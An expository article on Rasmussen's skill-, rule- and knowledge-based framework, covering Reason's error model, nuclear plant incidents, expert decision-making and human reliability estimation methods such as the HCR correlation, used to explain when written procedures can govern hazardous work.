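# Skill-, rule- and knowledge-based performance as a guide to when procedures can work

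## The three levels of performance

The skills, rules and knowledge (SRK) framework sorts what people do at work into three levels, according to the kind of mental control involved. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, developed it between the 1960s and the early 1980s while studying how operators run nuclear reactors and power stations, and how technicians find faults in electronic equipment. Skill-based performance is practised action that runs without conscious control once the person has started it. Rule-based performance means recognising a familiar kind of situation and applying a remembered or written rule to it. Knowledge-based performance means working out what to do from an understanding of the system, because no known rule applies. It does not mean being knowledgeable. A beginner who knows very little may have to reason through nearly all of a job that an operator with thirty years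 in the control room does mostly by skill and by rule.

Safety researchers use the framework to decide how to control dangerous work, especially which tasks a written procedure can govern. Procedures suit hazards that someone has foreseen, even if the person facing them has never met them before. When nobody has foreseen the situation, procedures fail and people have to reason from their understanding of the system.

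### Where the framework came from

Denmark set up the Risø laboratory to study peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and Rasmussen worked in its electronics group on the reliability of reactor instruments. As Kant (2016) recounts in *The Human as a System Component in Nuclear Installations*, engineers in the 1960s treated a nuclear plant's reliability as a matter of equipment alone. Rasmussen saw two practical reasons to consider the operator too. Designers can't anticipate every combination of rare faults, and it may cost too much to install extra equipment against the very rare ones. Operators have to deal with the faults that remain. The flexibility that lets them do this also makes them hard to predict, and in a 1976 report Rasmussen and a colleague called the human element "the imp of the system".

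Accident records of the time gave this concern some support. Rasmussen (1969), in *Man-machine communication in the light of accident record*, reviewed 29 serious accidents reported in the journal *Nuclear Safety* between 1959 and 1965. Fifteen had happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants treating radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot cells, the shielded chambers in which people handle such material. Most began during non-routine work such as first operation, experiments or maintenance. Human action set off roughly three quarters of the accidents, but a simple accidental movement played a part in only three. Rasmussen judged that in nearly all the cases the operators could have made the right decision and carried it out if they had known what state the plant was in. Similarly, in a review of about a hundred air accidents, most of the failures came when crews had to adjust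 their procedures while weighing many things at once, typically when landing in bad weather.

Rasmussen warned that so few and such complicated cases could support only very general conclusions, and that these involved subjective judgement. In about a third of the nuclear accidents, the operators had not followed an existing procedure, so somebody had anticipated the danger. These cases fit poorly with the later summary in *Ecological Interface Design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992), which took the review as evidence that operators erred in unfamiliar situations that designers had not anticipated, or could not have. The procedures that operators had not followed guarded against rare deviations and were awkward to use on ordinary days. Rasmussen thought operators very likely to "improve" such procedures in their normal work, reducing the safety margin.

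The difficulty seemed to lie in recognising the plant's state, so Rasmussen next studied how people diagnose faults. He asked electronics technicians known as good troubleshooters to think aloud into a tape recorder while they looked for faults in oscilloscopes, television receivers and other instruments. They ran through a series of simple checks, comparing each reading with what a working instrument would show, and seldom reasoned from how the circuit worked. They kept to this routine even on faults Rasmussen had chosen because an obvious short cut existed. *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator* (Rasmussen, 1976) reported the same attachment to routine after a detailed analysis of 40 such recordings.

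That paper also drew on recordings of operators starting up thermal power stations, which proved harder to interpret. The operators rarely mentioned dial readings. They talked about the state of the plant and the next task, and went into detail only when something unfamiliar happened. Rasmussen concluded that operators of process plants can usually manage the reasoning that an abnormal state requires, but may not switch to it under working conditions because habits that work well in normal operation tend to persist. The wider Risø programme, which Vicente (2001) surveys in *Cognitive engineering research at Risø from 1962–1979*, also included a prototype digital console in a research reactor and analyses of over 645 reports of human error in the nuclear and aviation industries.

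### What controls behaviour at each level

Rasmussen's 1969 sketch had four branches. An operator might respond automatically or recognise the situation from experience. If the situation was new to the operator, the designer might have foreseen it and written instructions. Otherwise, the operator had to predict the plant's behaviour from a detailed physical understanding of it. The version Rasmussen published in 1983, which safety researchers now use, has three levels. The middle level includes both rules learned from experience and rules read from a manual.

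At the skill-based level, a person forms an intention and the movements follow as one smooth pattern, as in picking up a glass, writing by hand or riding a bicycle. Most of these movements are too quick for the person to correct each one by watching its result, so they have to be controlled in advance, using an internal model of how the body and its surroundings behave. Engineers call this feedforward control. The senses mainly keep the model up to date. Conscious thought can adjust the performance as a whole, as when a driver decides to take care on a slippery road, but it does not direct the separate movements, and people generally cannot describe how they make them. Kant traces part of Rasmussen's thinking here to the French writer Xavier de Maistre, who described how, while he was daydreaming and toasting bread at a fire, his hand went to the tongs even though a burning log had fallen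 on them and heated them.

Rule-based performance strings such routines together. In a familiar kind of situation, a stored rule supplies the order of the steps. The rule may come from the person's own past successes, a colleague, an instruction or recipe, or earlier problem solving. Often nobody states the goal, because the situation that triggers the rule already implies it. Rasmussen compared the way people acquire such rules to the survival of the fittest, because a rule stays in use when it has worked. The rule therefore fits the system's past behaviour, and the person using it may not know why it works. The person can usually report the rule, though, unlike the workings of a skill. The boundary between skill- and rule-based performance is blurred, and depends on the person's training and attention.

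When no rule is available, control has to move up to the knowledge-based level. The person has to analyze the situation and what matters in it, and use that analysis to state an explicit goal. Then they think of possible plans and test each against the goal, either by trial and error on the real system, which may be dangerous, or by predicting in their head what the plan would do. To make these predictions, they need a mental model, an internal representation of how the parts of the system affect one another.

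Reasoning of this kind is slow, proceeds one step at a time and strains working memory. Vicente and Rasmussen hold that no level is better than the others overall, and cite an old experiment by the psychologist Egon Brunswik in which people estimated sizes either by eye or by arithmetic. More of those who calculated got exactly the right answer, but their answers also scattered more than ten times as widely, because some were badly wrong. Those who judged by eye were rarely exact but always close. One laboratory task cannot settle how a control room should run, and Vicente and Rasmussen caution against generalising from such results. But the experiment illustrates how people who leave a familiar routine gain the ability to deal with something new and lose speed and some protection against gross error.

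In Rasmussen's account, a single job usually involves all three levels at the same time. A driver on the way to work steers and brakes by skill and stops at red lights by rule. If a bridge is closed, the driver works out another route from a general knowledge of the town's layout, while still steering and stopping at red lights. Similarly, a plant operator reasoning about a strange reading still turns valves by practised movement and follows standing instructions for the rest of the plant. Checking whether a rule is achieving its purpose can also require reasoning, because the goal may be many steps ahead and the operator has to understand how the plant is responding in the meantime. Assigning a whole occupation, or even a whole shift, to one level therefore loses most of the framework's value.

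### Signals, signs and symbols

People also take in information differently at each level, as what Rasmussen called signals, signs and symbols. He illustrated all three with a flowmeter, whose needle shows the flow of fluid through a pipe fitted with a valve.

Suppose first that an operator has to hold the flow at a set value. The operator watches the gap between the needle and the mark and continuously adjusts the control to close it, much as a driver keeps a car in its lane. The reading is then a signal, a quantity in space and time that guides movement directly and has no further meaning for the operator.

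Now suppose the operator is checking the panel according to a few standing rules. With the valve open, a needle on the mark is fine, and a needle off the mark means the flow needs adjusting. With the valve closed, a needle at zero is fine, and a needle above zero means the meter needs recalibrating. Here the reading is a sign. It indicates a state that the operator can already name, and it prompts an action that convention or past experience links to that state.

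After the operator recalibrates the meter, the needle still stands above zero with the valve closed. The rule includes no further step, so the operator has to treat the reading as information about fluid in a pipe and ask how any could be flowing past a closed valve. There could be a leak. Used this way, the reading is a symbol. It refers to a concept, the flow, in the operator's model of how the pipe, valve and meter work together, and the operator can draw conclusions from that concept.

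The dial looks the same throughout, but how the operator uses it depends on the operator's intentions and expectations. Some displays suit one use more than another, and Surfing Complexity's *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, a 2026 post by an engineer who works on software services, gives some everyday examples. The height of the mercury in a thermometer corresponds directly to temperature, so it makes a good signal. A red traffic light means "stop" only to people who have learned that it does, so it is a sign. The error messages that a failing computer service logs take effort to interpret, and engineers have to read them as symbols.

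In Rasmussen's account, a sign can select or modify a rule, but it cannot support reasoning about how the system works. Operators therefore cannot use signs to make a new rule or to predict how a plant will respond to a new disturbance. The link between a needle above zero and a badly calibrated meter, for example, holds only as long as bad calibration is the usual cause. An operator who knows only that link can keep recalibrating the meter when the actual cause is a leaking pipe. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators searched for a procedure that fitted their readings, but nobody had written one.

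Going from signs to symbols is hard even for people with ample knowledge. In the 1969 paper, Rasmussen borrowed a case from the psychologist Jerome Bruner. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande was mapping the sky, recording each small area on one night and checking it on another. During one check, he found that a point of light had moved relative to its neighbours. Lalande knew that stars do not shift like that, so he crossed out the earlier observation and put a question mark beside the later one. The point of light was Neptune, which astronomers did not identify until about half a century later. In Rasmussen's 1983 terms, Lalande read the shift as a sign, one that indicated a recording error. That reading would usually have been correct, which is why the habit is so hard to break.

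### Why procedures belong to the middle level

A procedure is a written sequence of actions for someone to take when stated conditions hold. The simplest procedure is a single if-then rule, such as "If the valve is closed and the needle is above zero, then recalibrate the meter." A long emergency manual is a large collection of such rules, with many steps after each "then" and further conditions among those steps.

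Both halves of the rule match what people do at the rule-based level. The "if" describes a situation the reader can recognise from signs, and the "then" gives an action somebody has already chosen. The reader does not need to understand why the action works, because whoever wrote the procedure did the reasoning earlier, with time to think and no alarm sounding. A good procedure therefore lets an operator at the rule-based level benefit from a designer's knowledge-based work, though anything the designer left out will also be missing from the procedure.

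Written rules are less suited to the other two levels. In skilled movement, performers cannot say what information controls their actions, so a procedure writer has little to put down. In knowledge-based work, nobody can fill in the "if" of a rule because nobody has described the situation. This is consistent with Reason's observation in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour* that safety procedures are most abundant at the rule-based level. Following a procedure still draws on the other levels. Turning a valve takes skill, and a reader who finds that two procedures both seem to apply may have to reason about which one fits.

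A procedure can exist only for an event that its writers foresaw, whether or not the operator has met it before. Vicente and Rasmussen divide events in a plant into three types. Operators meet familiar events often and have the skills to handle them. Events of the second type are unfamiliar to operators, but designers have anticipated them and provided a procedure, an automatic control or some other aid. Events of the third type are unfamiliar to operators and no designer anticipated them, so the operators have to improvise.

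Designers cannot close that last gap by listing more events, because their list only ever includes representative cases that they judge likely and severe enough to consider. Reason notes that the novelty of an unforeseen situation often lies in an unlikely combination of individually familiar circumstances. For example, a manual may cover two faults separately but not the case where they occur together.

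## Finding the level at which a task is done

Most jobs mix all three levels, so an analyst has to split a job into steps and classify each one to find which parts a procedure can govern. A step is small enough when a single level describes all of it. "Restart the pump" is too large, because it includes turning valves, which an operator does by skill, and finding out why the pump stopped, which may take some thought.

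For each step, the analyst asks whether the person doing it has practised it enough to do it without conscious control. If so, the step is skill-based. If not, the analyst asks whether the person has a rule that covers the situation, in memory or on a page in front of them. The step is rule-based if they have one and knowledge-based if they don't. The analyst should also ask what would make the practised action or the rule fail, because people often keep using a skill or rule after it has stopped fitting the situation.

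A practised action often fails because something around it has changed. The psychologist James Reason gives an example in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* (2008). In the summer of 1982, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a country route the driver normally drove in a single-decker. A low railway bridge sheared off the top deck, killing six people. "It was not in my mind that I was driving a double-decker bus," the driver told the inquest. An analyst studying the route beforehand could have asked what would happen if the depot sent out a taller bus.

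According to Reason, rules fail in three ways. People may apply a good rule where it does not fit, as when a doctor in a flu epidemic sees a child with a fever and misses meningitis. They may apply a bad rule. The technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster had a habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them. Or they may fail to apply a good rule, such as a standard operating procedure.

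King Saud University's *Human Error Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), a set of lecture slides on Reason's work, lists several conditions that make errors like the doctor's more likely. The person may be meeting the first exception to a rule. The signs that the rule does not apply may be hard to notice when a lot of information arrives at once. A rule that has often worked may come to mind before a better one. An analyst can check a step for these conditions before anything goes wrong.

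### How people move between levels

Reason's Generic Error Modelling System (GEMS) describes how people come to work at one level or another. Reason (1990), in *Performance levels and error types*, took much of the system's structure from Rasmussen. Earlier researchers had mostly studied slips and lapses, in which people fail to do what they intended, separately from mistakes, in which they carry out an inadequate plan as intended. Reason wanted a single framework for both, and concluded from the evidence that it had to distinguish at least two kinds of mistake.

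The King Saud University slides describe two errors during a 1979 incident at the Oyster Creek nuclear plant that help to explain why. The first was a slip, in which an operator who meant to close two pump discharge valves, A and E, also closed B and C, which shut off all natural circulation of water to the reactor core. The crew then mistook the water level in the annulus, a ring-shaped space outside the core, for the level inside the shroud, the cylinder around the core. The two levels are usually the same, but closing the valves had made them differ, and the water inside the shroud stood only 56 inches above the fuel. A low-level alarm went off three minutes into the event and kept sounding, but the crew did not discover the error until half an hour later.

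The crew had misjudged the state of the plant, which made their error a mistake, but it also resembled a slip because a familiar interpretation had come up by habit. James Reason classed such errors as rule-based mistakes. Knowledge-based mistakes are those people make while reasoning about a problem for which they have no rule.

In GEMS, people do most everyday work by skill. From time to time they check whether their actions are going as planned and whether the plan still suits their goal. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Hazard Analysis* (2011) describes their behaviour between these checks as completely automatic. If a person misses a check, the routine can continue in the wrong direction. *Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) retells the episode that first interested Reason in the subject. He was making tea one afternoon in the early 1970s when his cat howled to be fed, and he spooned the cat food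 into the teapot. Stopping at the wrong moment to check where they are in a routine can also lead people to repeat or skip a step.

When a check reveals a problem, the person looks for a rule. They match what they can see against patterns they know, conclude that the system is in a certain state, and apply the remedy for that state. If the remedy doesn't work, they look for another match and try again. They start to reason from an understanding of the system only after this loop has failed to produce a satisfactory answer. They then carry out the resulting plan with skills they already have.

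Reason calls human beings "furious pattern matchers" and attributes this partly to the limits of conscious thought. People also tend to avoid careful reasoning even when a problem requires it. Falling back on a familiar response is usually sensible, because what has often worked in similar circumstances is a good guess when information is incomplete.

If GEMS is right, people may tackle a problem at a different level from the one it requires. The Three Mile Island operators, for example, needed to reason about what was happening inside the reactor, but kept searching for a procedure that fitted. In testimony to Congress that Rasmussen quoted, one of them, Mr. Frederick, described reading the water level gauge for the pressurizer, the tank that keeps the cooling water under pressure. He took the high reading to mean that the system held too much water. He said he had interpreted the gauge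 through the emergency procedure, which covered only the accidents that designers had considered. An analyst who had labelled this event "knowledge-based" would have correctly identified what it required but mispredicted what the crew would do for much of the time.

### Who is doing the task, and who foresaw it

The level depends on the person as well as the task. Rasmussen linked his three levels to the psychologist Paul Fitts's three phases of learning a skill. In the early, or cognitive, phase, a learner has to think about what to do. An intermediate phase follows, and in the final, or autonomous, phase, the learner performs the skill automatically. The same person can be in different phases for different variations of one job, depending on how often each comes up.

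Medical examples from Reason show that prescribing errors can arise at every level. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. Another physician knows that a patient with kidney problems needs an adjusted dose of a certain antibiotic but uses the wrong formula, which is a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who makes no adjustment because they don't know kidney patients need one has made a knowledge-based mistake. A rule exists for the junior doctor's case, and senior colleagues know it, so an analyst who asks only whether there is a rule would misclassify the step. The analyst has to ask whether this doctor knows the rule when writing the prescription.

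It helps to ask separately whether the performer is familiar with the situation and whether the procedure writer foresaw it. The answers form a two-by-two grid.

| | The procedure writer foresaw the situation | The procedure writer did not foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar to the performer** | The performer acts by skill or from a remembered rule. A written procedure mainly guards against forgotten steps and bad habits. | The performer has an unwritten rule from experience. Colleagues cannot use it until somebody tells them or writes it down. |
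| **New to the performer** | The performer can follow a rule that somebody else worked out. Written procedures add most here. | Neither the performer nor the manual has a rule, so the performer has to reason. |

GEMS does not separate the two columns. Reason assigns both to the rule-based level, whether a person is ready for a change in circumstances because they have met it before or because an instructor or designer anticipated it. But the difference matters when deciding where to put effort into procedures. In the top left cell, experienced people already know what to do, and may work from memory whatever the manual contains. In the bottom left cell, the junior doctor would have to work out from first principles something that others settled long ago, and may not realise that there is anything to work out. A dosing chart would make this a rule-based task, provided the doctor looked at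 it. Darby gives a similar example from aviation, the checklists in a pilot's quick reference handbook. Crisis checklists in general are meant for this cell.

The grid describes the actual situation, and people may be mistaken about which cell they are in. The Oyster Creek crew thought they were reading a familiar gauge in familiar conditions. A written procedure cannot help someone who sees no reason to open it, so a procedure for a rare event also needs a signal, such as an alarm, to prompt people to look for it.

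### Illustration: restarting a tripped pump

In this invented example, an experienced operator at a chemical plant has to restart a cooling-water pump that has tripped, meaning that a protective device has switched off its motor. Under the written procedure, the operator must find out which device acted and deal with the cause, then open the inlet valve and close the outlet valve. The operator then starts the motor and slowly opens the outlet valve, and must stop the pump if vibration rises above a stated limit.

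| Step | What the operator relies on | What could make it fail | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the outlet valve | Practised movement | The operator turns the valve of the neighbouring pump, which looks the same | Skill-based |
| Deal with a "low inlet pressure" trip | A rule: clean the inlet strainer, which catches debris | The pressure is low because the supply tank is nearly empty | Rule-based |
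| Start the motor and bring up the flow | A rule for the order of the steps, and practised movement for each one | The operator leaves out a step after an interruption | Rule-based, with skill |
| Respond to high vibration | A rule: stop the pump | The vibration sensor reads too low | Rule-based |
| Explain the vibration when the listed causes do not account for it | An understanding of the pump and its pipework | The operator's mental model leaves out the part that matters | Knowledge-based |

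Suppose the operator cleans the strainer and restarts the pump. The vibration climbs past the limit, and the operator stops the pump as the procedure requires. A troubleshooting sheet lists three causes (air in the line, a worn bearing and a misaligned shaft), and the operator finds none of them. GEMS predicts another pass through the rule-based loop. The operator may well clean the strainer again, because that fixed the problem the last three times the pump tripped.

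When that doesn't help either, the operator starts to reason. The pump ran smoothly until the outlet valve was about half open, when the vibration began, so perhaps the flow at that setting was shaking the outlet pipe. The operator remembers that a maintenance crew worked on the pipe last week, inspects it with the pump switched off, and finds that one of the supports is missing. The missing support may explain the vibration, but somebody has to test that hypothesis before relying on the pump again.

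"Dealing with the vibration" would have been too large a step to classify. The procedure's writer could require the operator to stop the pump without knowing what might cause the vibration, so a rule covered the urgent part of the work. Only the diagnosis required reasoning, and the operator could take more time over it because the pump was already off.

The same steps can fall at different levels for different people. A trainee in the first week has no settled routine for starting the pump and has to read each line of the procedure. This is the bottom left cell of the grid, where a written procedure is very useful. It can still be inadequate if it includes an instruction such as "vent the casing" without explaining how, because the trainee must then work out something the writer took for granted. A mechanic who once saw a missing support cause the same trouble at another plant might recognise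 the vibration at once, so for the mechanic the situation belongs in the top right cell. If the plant's engineers confirm the cause and add it to the troubleshooting sheet, the situation moves to the left-hand column for everyone.

### Whether analysts agree on the level

One objection to assigning levels is that it takes judgement, and different analysts may judge differently. Kohlhepp (2005), in *Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments Applied to Analytical Human Reliability*, studied analysts who estimate how likely nuclear plant operators are to fail at particular actions. She identified thirteen areas in which analysts have to use their own judgement even with software to guide them. One is choosing between skill-, rule- and knowledge-based performance, and in one of the software's methods this choice changes the estimated chance of failure. Analysts also divide actions into smaller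 ones in different ways, so they may disagree about the steps before they classify them.

Kohlhepp used the Comanche Peak nuclear plant as her example. Its analysis covered 52 actions that operators would take after an accident had begun, of which 44 were classed as rule-based, seven as skill-based and one as knowledge-based. The analysis drew these actions from models of how accidents would unfold if operators followed the plant's emergency procedures, so nearly every action already had a rule attached. An analyst who starts from the procedures will find mostly rule-based work, so these counts do not show that accidents rarely require reasoning.

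Smits, Janssen and colleagues (2009), in *Analysis of unintended events in hospitals*, tested a scheme for classifying the causes of incidents in Dutch hospitals. The scheme draws on Rasmussen's levels. They compared experienced analysts' original classifications of 150 reports with a second set of classifications. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.71 for the main categories and 0.63 for the subcategories, which they called substantial. Agreement on how many causes an event had was weaker, at 0.46, which suggests that splitting an event into parts may be less reliable than labelling the parts.

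These figures give little information about the three levels themselves, because the scheme also covers technical faults, organisational failings and patient factors. In *The nature and causes of unintended events reported at ten emergency departments*, Smits, Groenewegen and colleagues (2009) applied the scheme to 522 events and found 845 causes. They assigned a level to only 250 of these, of which 212 were rule-based. Another 260 were human errors that originated outside the department, for which the scheme has no level.

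Analysts who agree with each other when using one scheme may also disagree with those who use another. The hospital scheme defines a knowledge-based error as failing to apply existing knowledge to a novel situation. Reason's junior doctor lacked the knowledge, so an analyst using the hospital scheme might class the error as an organisational failure to pass knowledge on to new staff.

A more direct test was less encouraging. For a bachelor's thesis at the University of Twente, *Developing of a qualitative classification method for usability errors after Rasmussen*, Haar (2013) wrote a decision scheme for sorting usability problems into the three levels. Three raters tried it on problems from a usability experiment, but they did not agree enough to show that the scheme was reliable. Haar found no systematic flaw in the scheme and concluded that the raters had too little information, above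 all about what the user had intended. This is a small student project, but the explanation is plausible. A record that someone pressed the wrong button doesn't show whether they meant to press another one, which is a slip, or believed this was the right one, which is a mistake.

The best reply to the objection is that analysts can get much of the missing information by asking. The Comanche Peak analysis included interviews with operators about every action. An analyst classifying a step in advance can watch several people do it, ask them what they look for and what they would do if they didn't find it, and note where their answers differ. Disagreement over whether an operator turns a valve by skill or by a very familiar rule may make little difference to the procedure. But if one analyst thinks a rule covers the step and another thinks the operator will have to reason, they should find out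 which is right before anyone relies on a written procedure for it.

### Experts who recognise unusual situations

Another objection comes from the psychologist Gary Klein, who studied how experienced people make decisions in dangerous, fast-moving work. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), in his first interview with a fire chief, the chief told him, "I don't make decisions," and explained that he just followed protocol. When Klein asked to see the protocol, the chief admitted that nobody had written it down.

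For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco interviewed commanders about real, nonroutine fires that had demanded expertise, and examined 156 decision points. They found evidence that the commander had compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of them. In over 80%, the commander had used experience to recognize a familiar type of situation and had taken the typical action for it. They developed the recognition-primed decision model from these results. According to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Gary Klein's website, the model's most important claim is that experience allows people to produce a plausible option as the first one they consider.

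Rasmussen's levels are compatible with experts acting by recognition even in unusual incidents, because the level depends on whether the person has a rule that fits, and a rare incident can still fit a rule the person knows. A commander who sees an unusual fire as one of a known kind, and does what that kind requires, is working at the rule-based level with an unwritten rule. GEMS leads to much the same expectation, since in Reason's account people search for a familiar pattern before they try anything else.

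Klein's results should still change how analysts classify tasks. An analyst who knows a job only from its manual may label every event the manual omits as knowledge-based. Many of these events may belong in the top right cell of the grid, where experienced staff have a response that the organisation has not recorded. It is worth asking those staff before deciding that no rule exists, and the procedure writer may be able to write down their responses for less experienced colleagues.

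The study has limits as evidence about unforeseen situations. The commanders were describing past incidents, and people may remember a decision as simpler than it was. They were also experienced, and a new commander at the same fire would have had fewer familiar kinds of fire to draw on. Comparing options is only one form of reasoning, so a commander who considered a single course of action could still have thought carefully about how it would turn out. The percentages also don't show how often the first option was a good one. Klein (1995), in *Naturalistic Decision Making and Wildland Firefighting*, wrote that the model can also help explain bad decisions. A fire that looks typical but differs in one important respect could lead a commander to make the same error as in the case of the child with meningitis in the flu epidemic, and feeling confident would not help the commander notice the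 difference.

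## Estimating how often people err at each level

After assigning a level to each step of a job, an analyst needs to know how often people get such steps wrong. Accident and incident records are confusing on this point. Psychologists generally consider practised action less prone to error than action under conscious control, but researchers who sort recorded errors by Rasmussen's levels sometimes find that a large share are skill-based.

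### Errors and opportunities for error

Hobbs and Williamson (2002), in *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance*, proposed that the records mostly reflect how many chances for error each kind of work offers. They took 99 errors that 72 aircraft mechanics had reported, and observed 25 mechanics at work to estimate how many opportunities for each type of error a maintenance job presents. After they adjusted the error counts for these opportunities, skill-based performance was the most reliable, followed by rule-based and then knowledge-based performance.

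Some invented figures for a mechanic's month show how both observations can be true.

| Level | Actions | Errors | Errors per action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 10,000 | 20 | 0.002 |
| Rule-based | 500 | 5 | 0.01 |
| Knowledge-based | 20 | 2 | 0.1 |

Skill-based errors make up 20 of the 27 errors in the table, but a knowledge-based action is fifty times as likely to go wrong as a skill-based one. The last column gives the human error probability, which is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error.

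The study depended on mechanics reporting their own errors, which could bias the result in either direction. People usually notice slips quickly but often discover a mistaken diagnosis only when somebody else points it out. Missing reports of such mistakes would make knowledge-based work look more reliable than it is, so the real gap between the levels would be wider than the measured one. But mechanics may also not bother to report slips they corrected within seconds, which would make skill-based work look more reliable than it is. The number of opportunities for error also depends on how finely the observer divides the job into actions.

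Error rates alone do not establish Hobbs and Williamson's conclusion that efforts to reduce errors would do most good in the rule- and knowledge-based parts of a job. In the invented example, halving the skill-based rate would prevent ten errors a month, and halving the knowledge-based rate would prevent one. Which is better depends on how serious each error is and how hard it is to prevent. Raw counts are therefore still useful for finding where an organisation's errors are. For example, Hobbs (2004) reported that memory failures, rule violations and knowledge-based errors accounted for more than half of the errors in a survey of Australian aircraft maintenance engineers. But an analyst needs a rate to predict how likely a mechanic is to get a particular step wrong.

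### The Human Cognitive Reliability correlation

Nuclear engineers cannot get rates for emergency actions by watching people at work, because the emergencies hardly ever happen. In 1984 G. W. Hannaman, A. J. Spurgin and Y. D. Lukic proposed a way round this in a report for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research body of the American power industry. Their Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) correlation estimates the chance that a control room crew will fail to act in time. It has a separate curve for each of Rasmussen's levels, all with the same formula:

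P = exp(−[((T/T½) − c)/a]^b)

- P is the probability that the crew has not responded by the end of the time available.
- T is the time available.
- T½ is the median response time, within which half of all crews would respond.
- a, b and c are constants that depend on the level. The constant c is the fraction of the median time that passes before any crew responds, a stretches or compresses the curve along the time axis, and b sets its shape.

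The formula is a three-parameter Weibull distribution, which engineers also use to model the lifetimes of machine parts. For skill-based performance, a is 0.407, b is 1.2 and c is 0.7. With these values, P is one half when the time available equals the median response time, as it should be.

The analyst first adjusts the median time for the conditions, multiplying a nominal value by (1 + K1)(1 + K2)(1 + K3). K1 stands for the operators' experience, K2 for stress and K3 for the quality of the controls and displays. If the operators have insufficient experience, for instance, K1 is 0.44, which lengthens the median time by 44%.

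Hannaman's published example concerns a pressurised water reactor whose automatic shutdown has failed, so the crew has to shut it down by hand. He took the nominal median time as 25 seconds, 10 to detect the failure and 15 to act, but did not document the source of these figures. He rated the crew as well trained and the displays as good, which left the time unchanged. He set K2 at 0.28 for the stress of a potential emergency, which raised the median to 32 seconds. An engineering study had found that the crew would have about 79 seconds before the pressure rose too high.

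The ratio of the two times is 79/32, or about 2.47. Subtracting 0.7 and dividing by 0.407 gives about 4.35. Raising this to the power 1.2 gives 5.83, and exp(−5.83) is about 0.003. On this estimate, about three crews in a thousand would fail to shut the reactor down in time.

The estimate is very sensitive to the median time. If the median were 40 seconds instead of 32, the same curve would give about 0.02, nearly seven times as much. Without the adjustment for stress, the median would be 25 seconds and the estimate about 0.0002, so this one judgement about stress raised the estimate about seventeenfold.

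Choosing the wrong level can also change an HCR estimate by as much as two orders of magnitude, and analysts do not always agree on the level. Hannaman treated the shutdown as skill-based because the crew had practised a well-established procedure for it, even though the event was not routine. Another analyst could reasonably call it rule-based, since the crew has to recognise a rare condition and apply the rule for it.

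The model also requires each response to belong to a single level. In *A New Human Reliability Analysis Method Using Dynamics Concept*, Jae cites a benchmark study in which crews' responses did not fit neatly into any one of the three levels. Jae adds that stress might change the level of a response as well as slow it down, because an operator who forgets a rule under stress has to start reasoning, and so moves to a different curve. HCR does not allow for this because it treats stress and level as separate inputs.

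### What the simulator experiments supported

EPRI tested the correlation in its Operator Reliability Experiments, which timed operating crews' responses to emergencies in nuclear plant simulators. In *Interim results and conclusions of the EPRI operator reliability experiments program*, Worledge, Joksimovich and Spurgin (1988) described the basic hypotheses as "partially valid" and called for more work. Spurgin was also one of HCR's developers.

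In 2006, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviewed the methods in common use for estimating human error. *Evaluation of Human Reliability Analysis Methods Against Good Practices* reported that the final experimental results did not support using different Weibull constants for the skill-, rule- and knowledge-based curves, or the adjustments for experience, stress and the quality of controls and displays. The NRC concluded that the original HCR model was "not defensible".

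What did help to explain how much crews varied was the timing of the cues, that is, when alarms and readings appeared relative to when the crew had to respond. The type of reactor also made a difference. EPRI's revised method, HCR/ORE, keeps the idea of comparing the time available with the median response time but replaces the Weibull curves with a lognormal one:

P = 1 − Φ[ln(T/T½)/σ]

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given point, and σ measures how much response times vary from crew to crew. If the reactor crew again has 79 seconds and a median time of 32, the probability of responding too late is about 0.01 with an invented σ of 0.4 and about 0.13 with an invented σ of 0.8. The median time is the same in both cases, but many more crews are slow in the second.

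Ideally, analysts get the median and σ by running their own plant's crews through the scenario in a simulator. Otherwise they can ask operators to estimate the times or borrow values from similar scenarios in EPRI's experiments. The measured times should already include any effect of stress or poor displays, so the method has no separate multipliers for them.

The three levels may still differ in reliability, even though the experiments did not support a separate curve for each. The revised method is mainly for actions that operating procedures call for. If the experiments concentrated on such actions, most of what the crews did was probably rule-based, and there would have been little chance to measure how crews perform when no procedure applies.

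Some evidence also supports the expected order. *Learning Curves in Control Rooms* (Duffey and Saull, 2006) discusses curves that Hannaman and others had fitted to about 200 simulator tests. At any given moment after the first cue, the probability that the crew had not yet responded was lowest for skill-based actions and highest for knowledge-based ones. This evidence is limited because Hannaman could release the fitted curves but not the data behind them. Nobody outside the project could check how well the curves fitted, or how the analysts had decided which actions were knowledge-based.

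### Slow responses and wrong ones

Both versions of HCR estimate the probability that a crew responds too late. HCR/ORE adds a separate probability that the crew makes a slip while carrying out the response, such as turning the wrong switch. Neither version estimates how likely the crew is to misunderstand the situation and do the wrong thing. As the NRC points out, HCR/ORE in effect assumes that a crew will always reach the right diagnosis given enough time.

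A curve of response times would leave a serious gap at the knowledge-based level. It would not capture errors like those of the crews at Oyster Creek and Three Mile Island, who misjudged the state of their plants.

The assumption also leads to implausibly low failure probabilities when a crew has plenty of time. If the reactor crew in Hannaman's example had 160 seconds, five times the median, the skill-based curve would give a failure probability of about 4 in 100 million. Dougherty (1993), in *Context and human reliability analysis*, called such estimates "incredibly low" and described how analysts had tried to limit them. One accepted no probability below 0.00001. Dougherty and a colleague often capped the available time at one or two hours. These limits are sensible, but analysts choose them, and for actions with long deadlines the choice may largely determine the result.

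Dougherty also questions when a model should start timing the operators' response. After a leak of cooling water, operators know that the first supply will run out and that they will have to switch to recirculating water from the bottom of the containment building. They have trained for this and expect the alarm. Timing from the alarm leaves out the preparation they have already done, but timing from the beginning of the accident would be equally wrong, since they do not need to act yet.

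### Estimates from tables of tasks

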